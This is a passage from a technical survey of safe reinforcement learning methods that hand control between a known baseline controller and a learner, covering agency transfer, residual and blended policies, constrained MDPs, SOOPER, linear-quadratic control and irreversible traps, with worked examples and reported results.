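- a random number between 0 and 1 is no greater than pλᵏ, where k is the number of steps since the episode began.

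Otherwise the baseline acts. The record is the last estimate that met the first condition. An episode starts without a record, so the learner always takes the first step.

Suppose ν is 1 and the first estimate is −20. If the second is −18.5, the learner acts again and the record rises to −18.5. A third estimate of −18 exceeds the record by only 0.5, so the baseline acts unless the random draw succeeds. If the baseline then moves the system closer to its goal, the next estimate may be −17, and the learner takes control again.

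This test does not compare the two policies' actions in the current state. The learner would take control at −17 even if the critic valued the baseline's action at −15. The test also depends on the critic's accuracy, and the critic has little data to learn from early in training.

The random draw works as a schedule. In one experiment, p started at 0.8 and λ at 0.995, so the chance of a random turn was 80% at the start of an episode and halved about every 138 steps. These draws gave the learner an average of 160 steps in a 1,500-step episode, mostly near the beginning, which left the baseline time to recover.

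Between episodes, p and λ rise until both equal 1 at a time chosen in advance. From then on, the learner controls every step, regardless of its performance. The earlier method of Osinenko and colleagues has a similar critic test but no such deadline, so the baseline remains available as a fallback.

### What a functional baseline guarantees

Bolychev and colleagues call a baseline *functional* if it completes its task, even inefficiently. Formally, the system's distance from a set of goal states must shrink to zero with probability at least 1 − ε from every starting state.

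This condition rules out a vehicle that might overturn and stay overturned, because the baseline cannot succeed from that state. In a Markov decision process, a fixed baseline that always has at least a 1 − ε chance of reaching the goal must reach it with probability one, by Lévy's zero–one law.

The first theorem covers the period before handover is complete. It assumes a functional baseline, an upper limit on the critic's estimates and λ below 1. Under these assumptions, the baseline and learner together reach the goal with probability at least 1 − ε in an episode that never ends. Each time the learner passes the critic test, the record rises by at least ν, so the learner can pass only a limited number of times. The random draws also succeed only a finite number of times, so the baseline eventually has permanent control and takes the system to the goal.

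Real episodes may be too short for this argument to help. If the first estimate is −100, the upper limit is zero and ν is 0.01, the proof allows the learner to pass the critic test up to 10,001 times, but the episodes in the experiment lasted only 1,500 steps. Bolychev and colleagues present the theorem as an explanation of their results and state that it is not a guarantee.

A second theorem bounds how far the system strays and how long it takes to settle near the goal. It assumes that, with probability at least 1 − ε, the baseline keeps the system's distance from the goal below a known curve that falls to zero. It also assumes that the critic's estimates lie between two bounds that depend on the state, and that the algorithm cancels random turns whenever the critic's estimate is lower than at the start of the episode, which the tested algorithm does not do.

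Even under these assumptions, the time limit is long. With p = 0.8 and λ = 0.995, it takes more than 1,600 steps for the theorem to give a 95% assurance that the system will settle, even if the baseline can recover from any disturbance in one step. The proof also includes the baseline's failure probability ε only once, although the baseline restarts after each interruption and could stray each time. It would be more cautious to add up ε over all these restarts.

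The third theorem covers the learner after the baseline has gone. Suppose that, with the fallback still available, the system settles within a distance d of the goal with probability at least 1 − ε. Let D be the expected value of the largest gap between a run with the fallback and an independent run without it. For any r > 0, the learner alone then settles within d + r of the goal with probability at least

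1 − ε − D/r.

With ε = 0.01, D = 0.02 and r = 0.2, this is 0.89. To estimate D, the owner has to run the learner without the baseline, and could use the same runs to count how often the learner reaches the goal. Randomness in the environment also increases D. If an object moves at random and its position is part of the state, even two runs of the same policy will diverge, and the bound may be useless.

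### How well the learner reached the goal

Bolychev and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks of their own design. In the first, an underwater vehicle has to reach a target at the surface without entering a contaminated zone. The baseline steers towards the target and ignores the zone. In the second, a robot should collect a moving treasure and then drive to a goal, but the baseline drives directly to the goal.

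They trained each method for 3 million steps in ten runs, using either SAC or TD3, another off-policy actor-critic algorithm. The baseline stopped acting after 2.7 million steps, and the table shows results from the last 300,000, when the learner acted alone. The exceptions are the residual methods, which still use the baseline in this period because they add a learned correction to its action.

| Method | Vehicle reaches goal | Deepest entry into zone | Robot reaches goal | Robot collects treasure |
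|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency transfer, TD3 | 99.15% | 0.010 | 94.11% | 99.78% |
| Residual TD3 | 95.60% | 0.021 | 76.15% | 99.27% |
| TD3 alone | 76.35% | 0.015 | 31.69% | 99.89% |
| Agency transfer, SAC | 99.45% | 0.005 | 85.05% | 99.56% |
| Residual SAC | 99.10% | 0.012 | 66.62% | 98.86% |
| SAC alone | 90.25% | 0.007 | 11.04% | 99.78% |
| Baseline | 100% | 0.54 | 100% | 17.30% |

The advantage over the residual methods was clear in the treasure task but only 0.35 percentage points in the underwater task with SAC. SAC alone had a standard deviation of 29 points there, about what one complete failure in ten runs would produce. With agency transfer, the goal-reaching rate started high and dropped slightly as the baseline's influence faded. The paper shows total rewards only as learning curves, on which the method matched or exceeded its competitors.

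The handover schedule needed tuning. Removing the baseline too early reduced the goal-reaching rate in the underwater task. The setting that worked there (p = 0.8, λ = 0.995) gave the learner too much control in the treasure task, where it allows about seven times as many random turns as the setting chosen for that task. When Bolychev and colleagues switched off the critic test and kept only the random draw, the method still worked but usually earned less reward.

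### Why reaching the goal does not limit regret

A policy can reach the goal and still lose a lot of reward on the way. Suppose the reward is −1 for every step until the system reaches its goal, and the baseline gets there in 100 steps. If a learner acts for 1,000 steps without reaching the goal, and the baseline then takes over and reaches it in another 100, the baseline regret is 1,000. The first theorem doesn't limit this regret, because it allows the learner to act for any finite time.

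A lower goal-reaching rate does not prove that the learner has positive baseline regret, either. In the treasure task, the learner trained with TD3 collected the 50-point treasure in 99.78% of episodes and the baseline in 17.30%, a gain of about 41 points per episode. But the learner missed the goal in about 6% of episodes, and in those it kept receiving a penalty for its distance from the goal for up to 1,000 steps. Whether it still scored higher than the baseline overall depends on how far it was from the goal during those steps, which neither rate measures.

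### Letting the baseline start each episode

In agency transfer, the learner tends to act early in an episode and the baseline later. *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) uses the opposite order. The baseline, called the guide policy, acts for the first h steps, and the learner acts for the rest.

At first h is large, so the learner practises only the end of the task. The algorithm regularly measures how well the two policies perform together, and reduces h when the recent average is close to the best so far. Eventually h reaches zero and the learner plays whole episodes without the baseline.

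An owner might instead copy the baseline into the learning policy and continue training from there. Uchendu and colleagues found that this often fails for methods that use a critic. The critic starts untrained, and its poor estimates quickly push the policy away from the baseline's behaviour.

Starting near the end of the task helps most when rewards are rare. For example, a lock might open only after H correct choices in a row, with two options each time and no reward until the end. A learner that chooses at random opens it with probability 1/2ᴴ, so for H = 20 it needs about a million attempts on average. If the baseline can make the first 19 choices, the learner can discover the last one in a few attempts, then learn the one before it.

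For problems with S states and A actions, Uchendu and colleagues prove that after T episodes the learner's expected reward is short of the best policy's by at most order

C H^(5/2) √S A / √T.

The number of episodes needed for a given accuracy therefore grows like a power of H rather than like 2ᴴ, provided that C does not grow too fast. C measures how well the baseline covers the states that the best policy visits. At every step, the baseline must visit each of those states with at least 1/C of the best policy's probability, but it doesn't have to choose good actions there. A baseline that guesses at random does not help with the lock, because it almost never reaches the last choice, so C is of order 2ᴴ.

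The theorem covers a simplified algorithm that trains one step of the episode at a time, from last to first, for a fixed number of episodes. It also requires a learning method with limited regret on each one-step problem. Ignoring constants, with C = 10 and two possible states at each step, the bound is lower than 2ᴴ attempts only for locks with at least 38 choices. For shorter tasks, the evidence for the method comes from experiments.

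In simulated mazes, Uchendu and colleagues trained a guide policy from recorded data using an existing algorithm, IQL, and then continued training with and without jump-starting. With 100,000 recorded steps, jump-starting raised the average score in one large maze from 2.6 to 36.3. With a million steps, the scores were almost equal (62.9 and 62.4). With 1,000 steps, both scores were zero, probably because the guide was too poor to be useful. On a door-opening task with 100,000 recorded steps, jump-starting lowered the score from 50.2 to 28.5.

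In a simulated task, a robot had to pick up a specified object using camera images. With only 20 demonstrations, the jump-started learner succeeded 54% of the time, compared with 44% for the best alternative. Choosing h at random in each episode eventually worked about as well as reducing it gradually, though learning was slower at first. This suggests that starting from useful states matters more than the order in which the learner meets them.

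The theorem limits the shortfall of the *final* policy, but not losses during training. The learner starts untrained, yet it controls the end of each episode from the first stage onwards. That is acceptable if a failed grasp only wastes time, but not if the last few steps involve landing an aircraft.

### Adding a learned correction

*Residual reinforcement learning* keeps the baseline in control throughout and trains a correction that the system adds to the baseline's action. It needs no handover test, since the learner gains influence as its corrections grow. *Residual Policy Learning* (Silver, Allen and colleagues, 2018) sets the correction to zero at the start, so the system initially behaves exactly like the baseline. It also trains the critic alone before letting it change the correction, which reduces the risk that an untrained critic will make a good baseline perform worse.

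In one simulated task, the baseline pushed a block off the table because it was designed for a surface with more friction. After a million steps, the learner had corrected the push. A learner without the baseline still did not touch the block after the same amount of training.

In *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control*, Johannink, Bahl and colleagues (2018) tested the idea on a real robot arm that had to insert a block between two others without knocking them over. Their hand-designed controller could position the arm well but could not adapt to the way the blocks slid and tipped. Both the controller and the residual method succeeded in all 20 trials when the blocks were aligned. With the blocks misaligned, the controller succeeded in 2 of 20 trials and the residual method in 15. Training took less than three hours.

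*Residual MPC* (2025) applied the idea to robot locomotion. Its baseline uses model predictive control, which plans several steps ahead with a model, carries out the first action and then plans again.

Losses can occur during training even if the correction starts at zero. Johannink and colleagues add random noise to the correction so that the learner can explore, which means the system can do worse than the baseline from the first step. Any stability guarantee for the baseline applies only while the correction is zero or provably harmless. *Bayesian Controller Fusion* (2021) describes the resulting trade-off in two variants. Letting the learner change the controller's own parameters gives it more freedom but weakens the controller's safety guarantees. Allowing only linear corrections helps to preserve the guarantees but limits how much the learner can improve.

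### Blending according to experience

In RL-AR, a method from 2024, the learner gains influence at different rates in different states. Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems*, apply the action

β(s) × (baseline's action) + (1 − β(s)) × (learner's action),

where β(s) is a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on the state s. If the baseline would inject 2 units of insulin, the learner 4, and β is 0.9, the system injects 2.2.

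A small neural network sets the weight. The weight starts close to 1 in every state, so the baseline has almost full control. Training then adjusts the network to maximise the critic's estimate for the blended action. Frequently visited states provide more of the data, so the weight tends to change faster there and stay near 1 elsewhere. But the algorithm does not count visits, and a neural network can generalise, so training on common states could also lower the weight in a rare one.

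Tian and colleagues limit the difference in expected reward between the blended policy and the baseline. Their limit is a constant multiplied by (1 − β(s)) and by the distance between the two actions. Of the results for these methods, this is the closest to a bound on baseline regret, but it has two problems:

- The formula uses only the weight in the current state. If that weight is 1, the limit is zero, even though the learner may act very differently a few steps later. To be valid, the formula would need the lowest weight in any state the system might visit.
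- The constant grows with the number of states. With 100 states, a discount factor of 0.99, rewards between −1 and 1, and sensitivities of 1 to changes in the action, it is one million. The largest possible difference in reward is only 200, so the bound is informative only if (1 − β) times the distance between the actions is below 0.0002.

The experimental results were much stronger. Tian and colleagues simulated a chemical reactor, a pole balanced on a cart and two versions of blood-glucose control. The baseline used model predictive control with explicit safety limits and an inaccurate model of the system. The table gives the number of failures in the first 100 training episodes, averaged over five runs.

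| Method | Glucose | Glucose, detailed model | Reactor | Cart and pole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-AR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Baseline alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Residual method | 7.8 | 5.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| SAC alone | 19.0 | 59.4 | 99.2 | 93.6 |

The residual method also used a model predictive controller, so its failures show the risk of adding an unrestricted correction to a safe action. After training, RL-AR scored higher than the baseline on all four tasks. On the simpler glucose task, for example, RL-AR scored −1.37 and the baseline scored −4.55. RL-AR also scored higher than SAC on three tasks and came close on the fourth.

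On the reactor and cart tasks, RL-AR never broke a safety limit, but it still incurred regret because it earned less reward than the baseline in some early episodes.

The protection also depends on the accuracy of the baseline's model. In further glucose tests, Tian and colleagues changed two properties of the simulated patient without updating that model. RL-AR remained safe until both true values were at most 37.5% of those the model assumed. In the worst cases beyond that point, all of the first 100 episodes failed. The baseline caused these failures because its model predicted that harmful doses would be safe.

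### Keeping or removing the baseline

| Method | How it combines actions | What gives the learner more influence | Baseline after training | What the theory limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency transfer | Switching | A record critic estimate, or a scheduled random draw | Removed | The chance of missing the goal |
| Jump-start | One switch per episode | Joint performance close to its best so far | Removed | The final policy's shortfall, given coverage |
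| Residual | Adding | Training of the correction | Kept | No general limit |
| RL-AR | Blending | The critic's estimate for the blended action | Kept | The difference in reward from the baseline, with many conditions |

Removing the baseline saves computing time, which matters if the baseline has to solve a planning problem at every step. But the system loses a policy that could correct the learner's mistakes. In RL-AR, the baseline's weight can approach zero but never reach it, so the baseline always has some influence. Safety filters also stay active after training, but they are designed to block unsafe actions, not to improve on the baseline.

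None of these handover rules tracks how much reward the learner has lost relative to the baseline. Jump-starting would be easiest to adapt, because it already measures performance before each reduction in h. The owner could require the combined policy to earn at least as much as the baseline, not just come close to its own previous best. This would stop the learner from gaining more control while the combined policy earns less than the baseline, but it would not limit how much reward the learner loses at each stage before passing the test.

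## Can a known safe controller keep a learner within separate safety limits?

Earning enough reward and avoiding harm are separate requirements. RL-AR sometimes stayed safe but earned less than its baseline, and a learner can earn more than its baseline while doing too much harm. For example, the owner of a delivery robot might want at least 90% of the baseline's reward and an average of at most 2 units of collision damage per episode.

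| Policy | Average reward | Average damage | Earns enough? | Damage within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Faster route | 13 | 4 | Yes | No |
| Staying parked | 0 | 0 | No | Yes |

The owner could instead subtract a penalty for damage from the reward. With a penalty of 0.5 per unit, the faster route still scores higher than the baseline, 11 to 9.5. The baseline scores higher only if the penalty exceeds 1, and the owner cannot work out this threshold without already knowing how much reward each policy earns and how much damage it does.

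### Constrained Markov decision processes

In a *constrained Markov decision process*, each step produces a *cost*, such as collision damage or energy used, in addition to the usual reward. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total cost per episode is at most a limit C. StepMix's limit on lost reward is the special case where the cost is the reward a policy fails to earn.

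Many algorithms for this problem meet the limit only after they finish learning. Safe exploration is harder because the policy used in every episode must meet the limit, except with a small probability δ. The limit still applies to a policy's average cost, so individual episodes can exceed it. A policy that causes 20 units of damage in one episode out of 20, and none in the others, has an expected cost of 1 and satisfies the robot owner's limit.

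The learner has no data in the first episode, so it must already know a policy that meets the limit. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024) points out that many applications have a "do-nothing" policy that breaks no constraint. A parked robot can stay where it is, for example, but a drone in flight would fall if it switched off its motors.

The baseline also needs *slack*, κ = C − b, where b is the baseline's expected cost or a known upper limit on it. Slack plays the same role for cost as the conservative budget does for reward, except that the learner cannot save it between episodes.

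The learner in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) uses the slack in two stages. It first plays the baseline until a pessimistic estimate of the baseline's cost falls below the midpoint between b and C, which is 1.5 for the robot. From then on, it plays the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is within the limit. With high probability it never breaks the limit, and over K episodes the main term of its regret is of order √K/κ. Earlier algorithms with regret of order √K also allowed total violations of order √K.

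### Mixing the baseline with an uncertain policy

A learner can also begin exploring in the first episode if it does so rarely enough. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, analyse an algorithm called S-OPS that works this way. At the start of each episode, the learner chooses at random between the baseline and an uncertain policy, then follows its choice to the end. Let w be an upper confidence bound on the uncertain policy's expected cost. If w exceeds C, the learner chooses the uncertain policy with probability

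(C − b)/(w − b) = κ/(w − b).

Suppose the robot cannot cause more than 6 units of damage in an episode. Before it has any data on the faster route, w is 6, so it takes that route with probability 1/5. The expected damage is then at most 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 6 = 2, the limit. If data show that the route is less harmful and w falls to 3, the probability rises to 1/2. Once w is 2 or less, the robot no longer needs the baseline. If the baseline's expected damage were 1.9 instead of 1, the initial probability would be 0.1/4.1, or about one episode in 41.

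As with EpsMix, the limit holds only for the average over the random choice, not for each episode.

The mixing rule also explains why regret grows as the slack shrinks. If λ is the probability of playing the baseline, rearranging the formula gives

λκ = (1 − λ)(w − C).

The right-hand side is the uncertain policy's apparent excess cost, weighted by how often the learner runs it. Running it provides data that lower the estimates, and Zuo and Stradi prove that the weighted excess adds up to order √T over T episodes. The expected number of baseline episodes, in which the learner may earn less than under the best policy, is therefore at most of order √T/κ. An earlier analysis of S-OPS gave a factor of 1/κ² when the slack κ is below 1, because it did not weight the estimation errors by how often the learner ran the uncertain policy.

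### Finding a safer baseline first

A baseline may have little slack even though other policies have plenty. For the robot, staying parked has a slack of 2. Let ρ be the largest slack that any policy can achieve. Zuo and Stradi's own algorithm, MA-OPS, first looks for a baseline whose slack is close to ρ, then runs S-OPS with it. After each exploratory episode, the search does the following:

1. It computes an optimistic estimate of ρ and the policy that appears to achieve it.
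2. If the original baseline's slack is at least half of this estimate, it keeps the original baseline and stops.
3. Otherwise, it computes a pessimistic estimate of the new policy's slack. If that is at least half of the optimistic estimate, the new policy becomes the baseline and the search stops.
4. If neither policy qualifies, it mixes the new policy with the original baseline, using the rule above, until it has collected another exploratory episode.

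Suppose the original slack is 0.1 and the optimistic estimate is 1.6. A new policy with a pessimistic slack of 0.5 fails the test. With more data, the optimistic estimate falls to 1.2 and the policy's pessimistic slack rises to 0.7, so it passes and becomes the new baseline. Its slack is at least 0.7 and no policy's slack exceeds 1.2, so it has at least half of the largest possible slack. For an uncertain policy with w = 6 and C = 2, the new baseline raises the probability of exploring from 2.4% to 15%.

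The search selects the new baseline only for its low cost. This baseline may earn very little reward, but the learner needs it just to offset the cost of exploring.

MA-OPS has regret of order √T/ρ + 1/(κρ), compared with √T/κ for S-OPS, leaving out factors that depend on the size of the problem. With κ = 0.01, ρ = 0.5 and a million episodes, these expressions equal 2,200 and 100,000. But the omitted factors are large. For 25 states, four actions and five steps per episode, the bound on the length of the search is about 12.5 million episodes even without its constants and logarithms, so the theorem does not guarantee that the search would finish within a million episodes.

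No algorithm that meets the limit in every episode can have a better dependence on T, κ and ρ, up to logarithmic factors. To see where √T/ρ comes from, suppose the most rewarding action has a cost of either exactly C or C + 1/√T, a difference too small to detect reliably in T episodes. To be safe in the second case, the learner must choose a less rewarding action, with cost ρ below C, about 1/(ρ√T) of the time. In the first case this caution is unnecessary, and it loses reward of order √T/ρ over T episodes.

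A learner without any known safe policy has to accept some violations. Liu and colleagues also study a learner that knows some policy has expected cost b, but not which one. They keep its total excess cost below a constant, however long the run, but episodes below the limit can cancel earlier ones above it. In *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026) instead add up the excess at every step without cancellation, much as one-sided baseline regret does for reward. Their bound on the total is of order √K.

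### SOOPER: handing control back in time

The algorithms above keep estimates for a finite list of states and choose a policy before each episode starts. SOOPER, by Wendl and colleagues, works with continuous states and can return control to the baseline partway through an episode. They train the baseline, which they call the prior policy, in a simulator or on recorded data, and make it cautious enough to meet the limit even if its model of the system is somewhat wrong.

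Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost, assuming that the learner takes its proposed action and the baseline controls every later step. If the sum is below the limit, the learner acts. Otherwise, the baseline takes over for the rest of the episode. With a limit of 10, an episode might go like this:

| Step | Cost so far | Predicted future cost | Allowance for uncertainty | Sum | Who acts |
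|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 7 | Learner |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 9 | Learner |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 | Baseline, until the end |

The check at step 2 already allowed for the baseline taking over at step 3, at a total cost of at most 9. If the learner proposes an action at step 3 that is too risky, the baseline acts instead and the total cost stays within the limit.

The allowance comes from a learned model of the system. Finding the plausible model with the highest cost would take too much computation, so SOOPER adds a penalty to the cost of each predicted step in proportion to the model's uncertainty at that step. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with the right multiplier, the penalized cost is at least as high as the cost under any plausible model.

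Their safety theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. The reasoning works when transitions are deterministic, but it has a gap when they are random, which the theorem allows. Suppose the limit is 1 and the baseline has zero cost. A risky action causes damage of 2 with probability 0.4 and otherwise has zero cost, so its expected cost is 0.8 and it passes the test. If there is no damage, the cost so far is still zero and the learner can take the same risk again. The expected cost of this strategy over two attempts is 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 1.28, which is over the limit. The proof bounds the cost of a handover at a given step, but does not account for the learner taking new risks whenever earlier ones have caused no damage. One remedy would be to count each action's expected extra cost, whatever the outcome, as Xu and colleagues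 do for lost reward. The second attempt would then bring the total to 1.6 and fail the test.

The theorem also discounts later damage. With a discount factor of 0.99, damage at step 300 counts only about 5% as much as the same damage at the start.

### How SOOPER plans around the handover

If the learner's training ignored the handover, it might keep choosing routes that the safety test interrupts. SOOPER therefore trains it in simulated episodes that end as soon as the test would hand over control. The learner then receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of what the baseline would earn from there. If the baseline would earn 5, avoiding the handover is better when the learner can find a safe way to earn 8, but handing over is better when it can't find a safe way to earn more.

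This turns the constrained problem into an ordinary one, so standard deep reinforcement learning methods can solve it. When Wendl and colleagues removed the early endings in two tasks, the learner kept incurring high costs because its training included no information about the handovers.

The learner also earns a bonus in simulation for visiting states where the model is uncertain. Some of these states may lead to higher rewards. Data from others reduce the allowance for uncertainty, so more policies pass the safety test. Earlier methods often explored for information first and pursued reward only afterwards, which meant they could bound only the final policy's shortfall.

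Wendl and colleagues bound the total regret over N episodes, relative to the best policy within the limit, by order Γ^(7/2) √N. Γ measures how much there is to learn about the system from the data, and it can grow with N. The bound grows more slowly than N only if Γ grows more slowly than N^(1/7), which is true of very smooth systems but not of all the systems the assumptions allow.

### What the SOOPER experiments found

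In five simulated tasks, Wendl and colleagues trained the baseline on a system with the wrong physical properties, such as a pole of the wrong length, then let SOOPER learn on the correct system. SOOPER stayed within the safety limit throughout training on every task. It also improved on the baseline at least as much as any competing method that met the limit. It remained safe when the researchers disturbed every action by up to 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1, although the theory assumes a different kind of noise.

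The most realistic test used a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Hitting a tyre counted more heavily against the safety limit when the car had more kinetic energy. Over five runs, SOOPER started from a policy trained in a simulator and roughly doubled the reward, while collisions stayed within the limit on average. It also safely improved on a policy trained from about ten minutes of recorded driving.

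In a further test, a baseline that could do the task was more useful than one that only stopped. Wendl and colleagues halved the size of the goal in a navigation task and compared two fallbacks, a policy trained on the larger goal and a hand-written braking rule. Both kept the learner within the limit, but it learned more slowly with the braking rule. With either fallback, learners that trained their own policy from scratch had not learned the task after 200 episodes.

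These results support the method more than the theorem. The experiments measure uncertainty by the disagreement among several neural networks, and nothing guarantees that the networks will disagree wherever they are wrong. The reported costs are also averages, so single episodes could still have had high costs.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, requires each new policy to meet a slightly stricter limit in every model in a sample of plausible ones. It also replaces the exploration bonus, which needs careful tuning, with a requirement that each episode provide enough information. The learner then explores only when the most rewarding policy would teach it too little. The guarantee needs enough samples for at least one to be close to the real system. With four state variables, a bound of 3 on the starting model's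 error (in the paper's measure) and δ = 0.05, the formula requires at least 200 million samples. Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer were enough in practice, including on real hardware.

### A cost limit at every step of every episode

A limit on expected cost is little comfort to the operator of a data centre if the servers overheat once. Yang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior*, require the learner's cost to stay close to the baseline's at every step, in every episode, whatever happens. After h steps, the learner's total cost must be at most

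(1 + λ) × (the baseline's total cost) + hb,

where the operator chooses λ and b. With λ = 0.1 and b = 0.05, if the baseline would have incurred a cost of 4 in the first ten steps, the learner may incur at most 4.9.

The comparison assumes that both policies face the same random events in the episode, such as the same changes in demand. A learner that copies the baseline therefore has the same cost and cannot break the limit through bad luck, as could happen in the two independent runs of the coin-flip policy.

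The learner cannot observe what the baseline would have cost, because the baseline is not running. Yang and colleagues assume that small changes in an action or state cause only small changes in costs and later states, and that the learner knows upper limits on these effects. They also assume a known limit on how far apart two runs of the baseline can drift after starting in slightly different states. These limits give a number Γ such that moving an action a distance x away from the baseline's adds at most Γx to the cost over the rest of the episode.

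The learner keeps an allowance, which grows by b at every step, or by slightly more if every step has a known minimum cost. It may choose any action for which Γx is within the allowance, where x is the distance between that action and the baseline's. If a neural network proposes an action beyond this limit, the learner takes the nearest permitted one. Suppose b = 0.05 and Γ = 0.5. The first action may differ from the baseline's by up to 0.1. If the learner copies the baseline then, the allowance doubles and the second action may differ by up to 0.2. Observed costs can increase the allowance further, because a high cost after only small deviations implies that the baseline's cost would have been high too.

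The method is more useful when the baseline corrects disturbances quickly. In a 100-step episode where all the sensitivities are 1, if the baseline halves any disturbance at each step, Γ is about 5 at the start and the first action may differ from the baseline's by 0.01. If disturbances never shrink, Γ is 199 and the first action may differ by only 0.00025.

The guarantee holds with certainty, but it can permanently limit the learner's reward. If the best unconstrained policy acts very differently from the baseline, the learner loses some reward in every episode, and its regret relative to that policy grows in proportion to the number of episodes K. Some gap is unavoidable, but the rule used by Yang and colleagues also forbids actions that would have been safe, so a less cautious rule might reduce the gap they call unavoidable. Regret relative to the best policy that obeys their rule grows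 only like √K, up to logarithmic factors, when the transition model is linear in known features.

They tested the method on scheduling computing jobs, aiming to improve carbon efficiency and revenue without giving users worse service than an existing policy did. Their learner never broke this service limit, while ordinary and constrained reinforcement learning sometimes did.

### A stabilising controller and small random inputs

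Control engineers have long studied a case in which the main danger is that the system runs out of control. In the *linear-quadratic regulator* problem, the state x and the control input u are lists of numbers, and the next state is

Ax + Bu + random noise.

The matrices A and B are unknown. The cost at each step is quadratic in the state and the input, so it rises with the square of their size. A controller K sets the input u = Kx, and it is *stabilising* if disturbances die out instead of growing.

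With a single state variable, A might be 1.2 and B might be 1. With no input, any disturbance grows by 20% per step, or about 9,000-fold in 50 steps, so doing nothing is not a safe policy here. The controller u = −0.7x turns 1.2x into 0.5x, so disturbances halve at each step.

In *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR* (Simchowitz and Foster, 2020), the learner starts with a known stabilising controller and uses it until its estimates of A and B are accurate enough to rely on a controller based on them. It then works in stretches that double in length. At the start of each, it re-estimates A and B and computes the controller that would be best if the estimates were exact. It adds small random inputs to the controller's output and reduces their size as its estimates improve.

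The random inputs are necessary because the learner cannot determine both A and B from a fixed controller's data, however much it collects. Under u = −0.7x, the learner sees only that the next state is about 0.5x. That fits A = 1.2 and B = 1, but also A = 1.9 and B = 2, which require different controllers.

Larger random inputs improve the estimates but increase the control cost. Inputs with variance v add a cost of order vT over T steps. Estimation error also makes the controller imperfect, which adds a cost proportional to the square of the error. This second cost adds up to order 1/v, apart from logarithms. The two costs are equal when v = 1/√T, which gives regret of order √T relative to the best linear controller. For 10,000 steps, v is 0.01 and each cost is about 100, ignoring constants.

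Simchowitz and Foster prove that no algorithm can improve on the √T rate, so more elaborate exploration would bring little benefit. The known controller's quality affects only the part of the bound that stays nearly constant as T grows, so the controller does not have to be good. Because the known controller is linear, the √T bound also limits the learner's loss relative to it.

In Chen and Hazan (2020), *Black-Box Control for Linear Dynamical Systems*, the learner starts without a stabilising controller and has to find one by applying large inputs to a system that may already be unstable. Its regret still grows only as √T for quadratic costs, or T^(2/3) for more general ones, but with an added start-up cost that is exponential in a measure of the system's size. They prove that every learner faces an exponential start-up cost on some systems, even without noise, because the state can grow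 exponentially before the learner has enough information to control it. If the state doubles at each step and the learner needs 20 steps to identify the system, the state grows about a million-fold and a quadratic cost about a trillion-fold. In the theory, this fixed cost becomes negligible per step over a long enough run, but a real machine would probably break first, and later learning could not undo the damage.

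## What can be guaranteed when a mistake cannot be undone?

A machine that breaks during training earns no further reward, however much its controller has learned. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) calls a state a *trap* if entering it makes regret grow in proportion to the length of the run, whatever the learner does next.

Suppose the baseline always plays action A, which earns 0.5 per step. Action B permanently changes the reward to 1 per step in one version of the world and to 0 in the other. The two versions look identical until the learner tries B. Over 1,000 steps, a learner that tries B immediately earns 500 more than the baseline in the first version and 500 less in the second. A learner that never tries B matches the baseline in both versions but misses a gain of 500 in the first. If it waits until step 501, it misses 250 in the first version and loses 250 in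 the second. Whenever it tries B, the missed gain in the first version and the loss in the second add up to 500, and choosing the time at random does not change this.

The conservative constraint limits the loss but leaves little to gain. With α = 0.1, the learner must finish with at least 450, so it cannot risk B until it has played the baseline for 900 steps. B can then add at most 50. If the run has no known end, the learner can never try B.

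Kosoy's own example is harsher, because the learner has no baseline. One of two actions earns a reward of 1 per step and the other leads to a trap, and the learner has to guess which is which on its first choice.

### How regret bounds assume recovery

Most learning algorithms eventually try every action. Suppose a learner picks one of two actions at random in 1% of steps, and one of the actions leads to a trap. After 1,000 steps, there is a 99.3% chance that it has entered the trap through these random choices alone.

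Proofs of low regret usually rule out irreversible mistakes by assuming that actions have no lasting effects, that the system resets after each episode or, as with CUCRL2, that no policy can get stuck.

Some definitions of regret allow traps but barely penalize them, because they compare the learner with the best policy *starting from the learner's current state*. Once trapped, the learner earns nothing, but no other policy could earn anything from that state either, so the learner's regret stops growing.

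The cost limits in the previous section rely on a policy that the learner already knows is safe. The learner can instead ask a *mentor*, a baseline policy that shows what it would do in the current situation, with a penalty for each question. In experiments, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, trained agents to detect and avoid states that they could not leave without help, and to ask for help if they entered one. A robot arm might need such help after pushing an object off a table, but if nobody can reverse the mistake, the learner has to ask before it acts.

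### Maximising the chance of survival

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a learner whose only aim is to avoid catastrophe, meaning an irreparable error. At each step, the learner observes the situation and either acts or asks a mentor for help. The payoff for an action is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The product of these payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run.

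Multiplying the chances of surviving each step reveals small risks that averaging them would hide. If the mentor survives each step with probability 0.99999 and the learner with probability 0.999, their average payoffs differ by less than 0.001. Over 1,000 steps, however, the mentor's chance of survival is 99% and the learner's is 37%. Regret is the difference between these two chances, which is 0.62. In the version that Plaut and colleagues presented in 2025, regret is the difference between the logarithms of the two chances.

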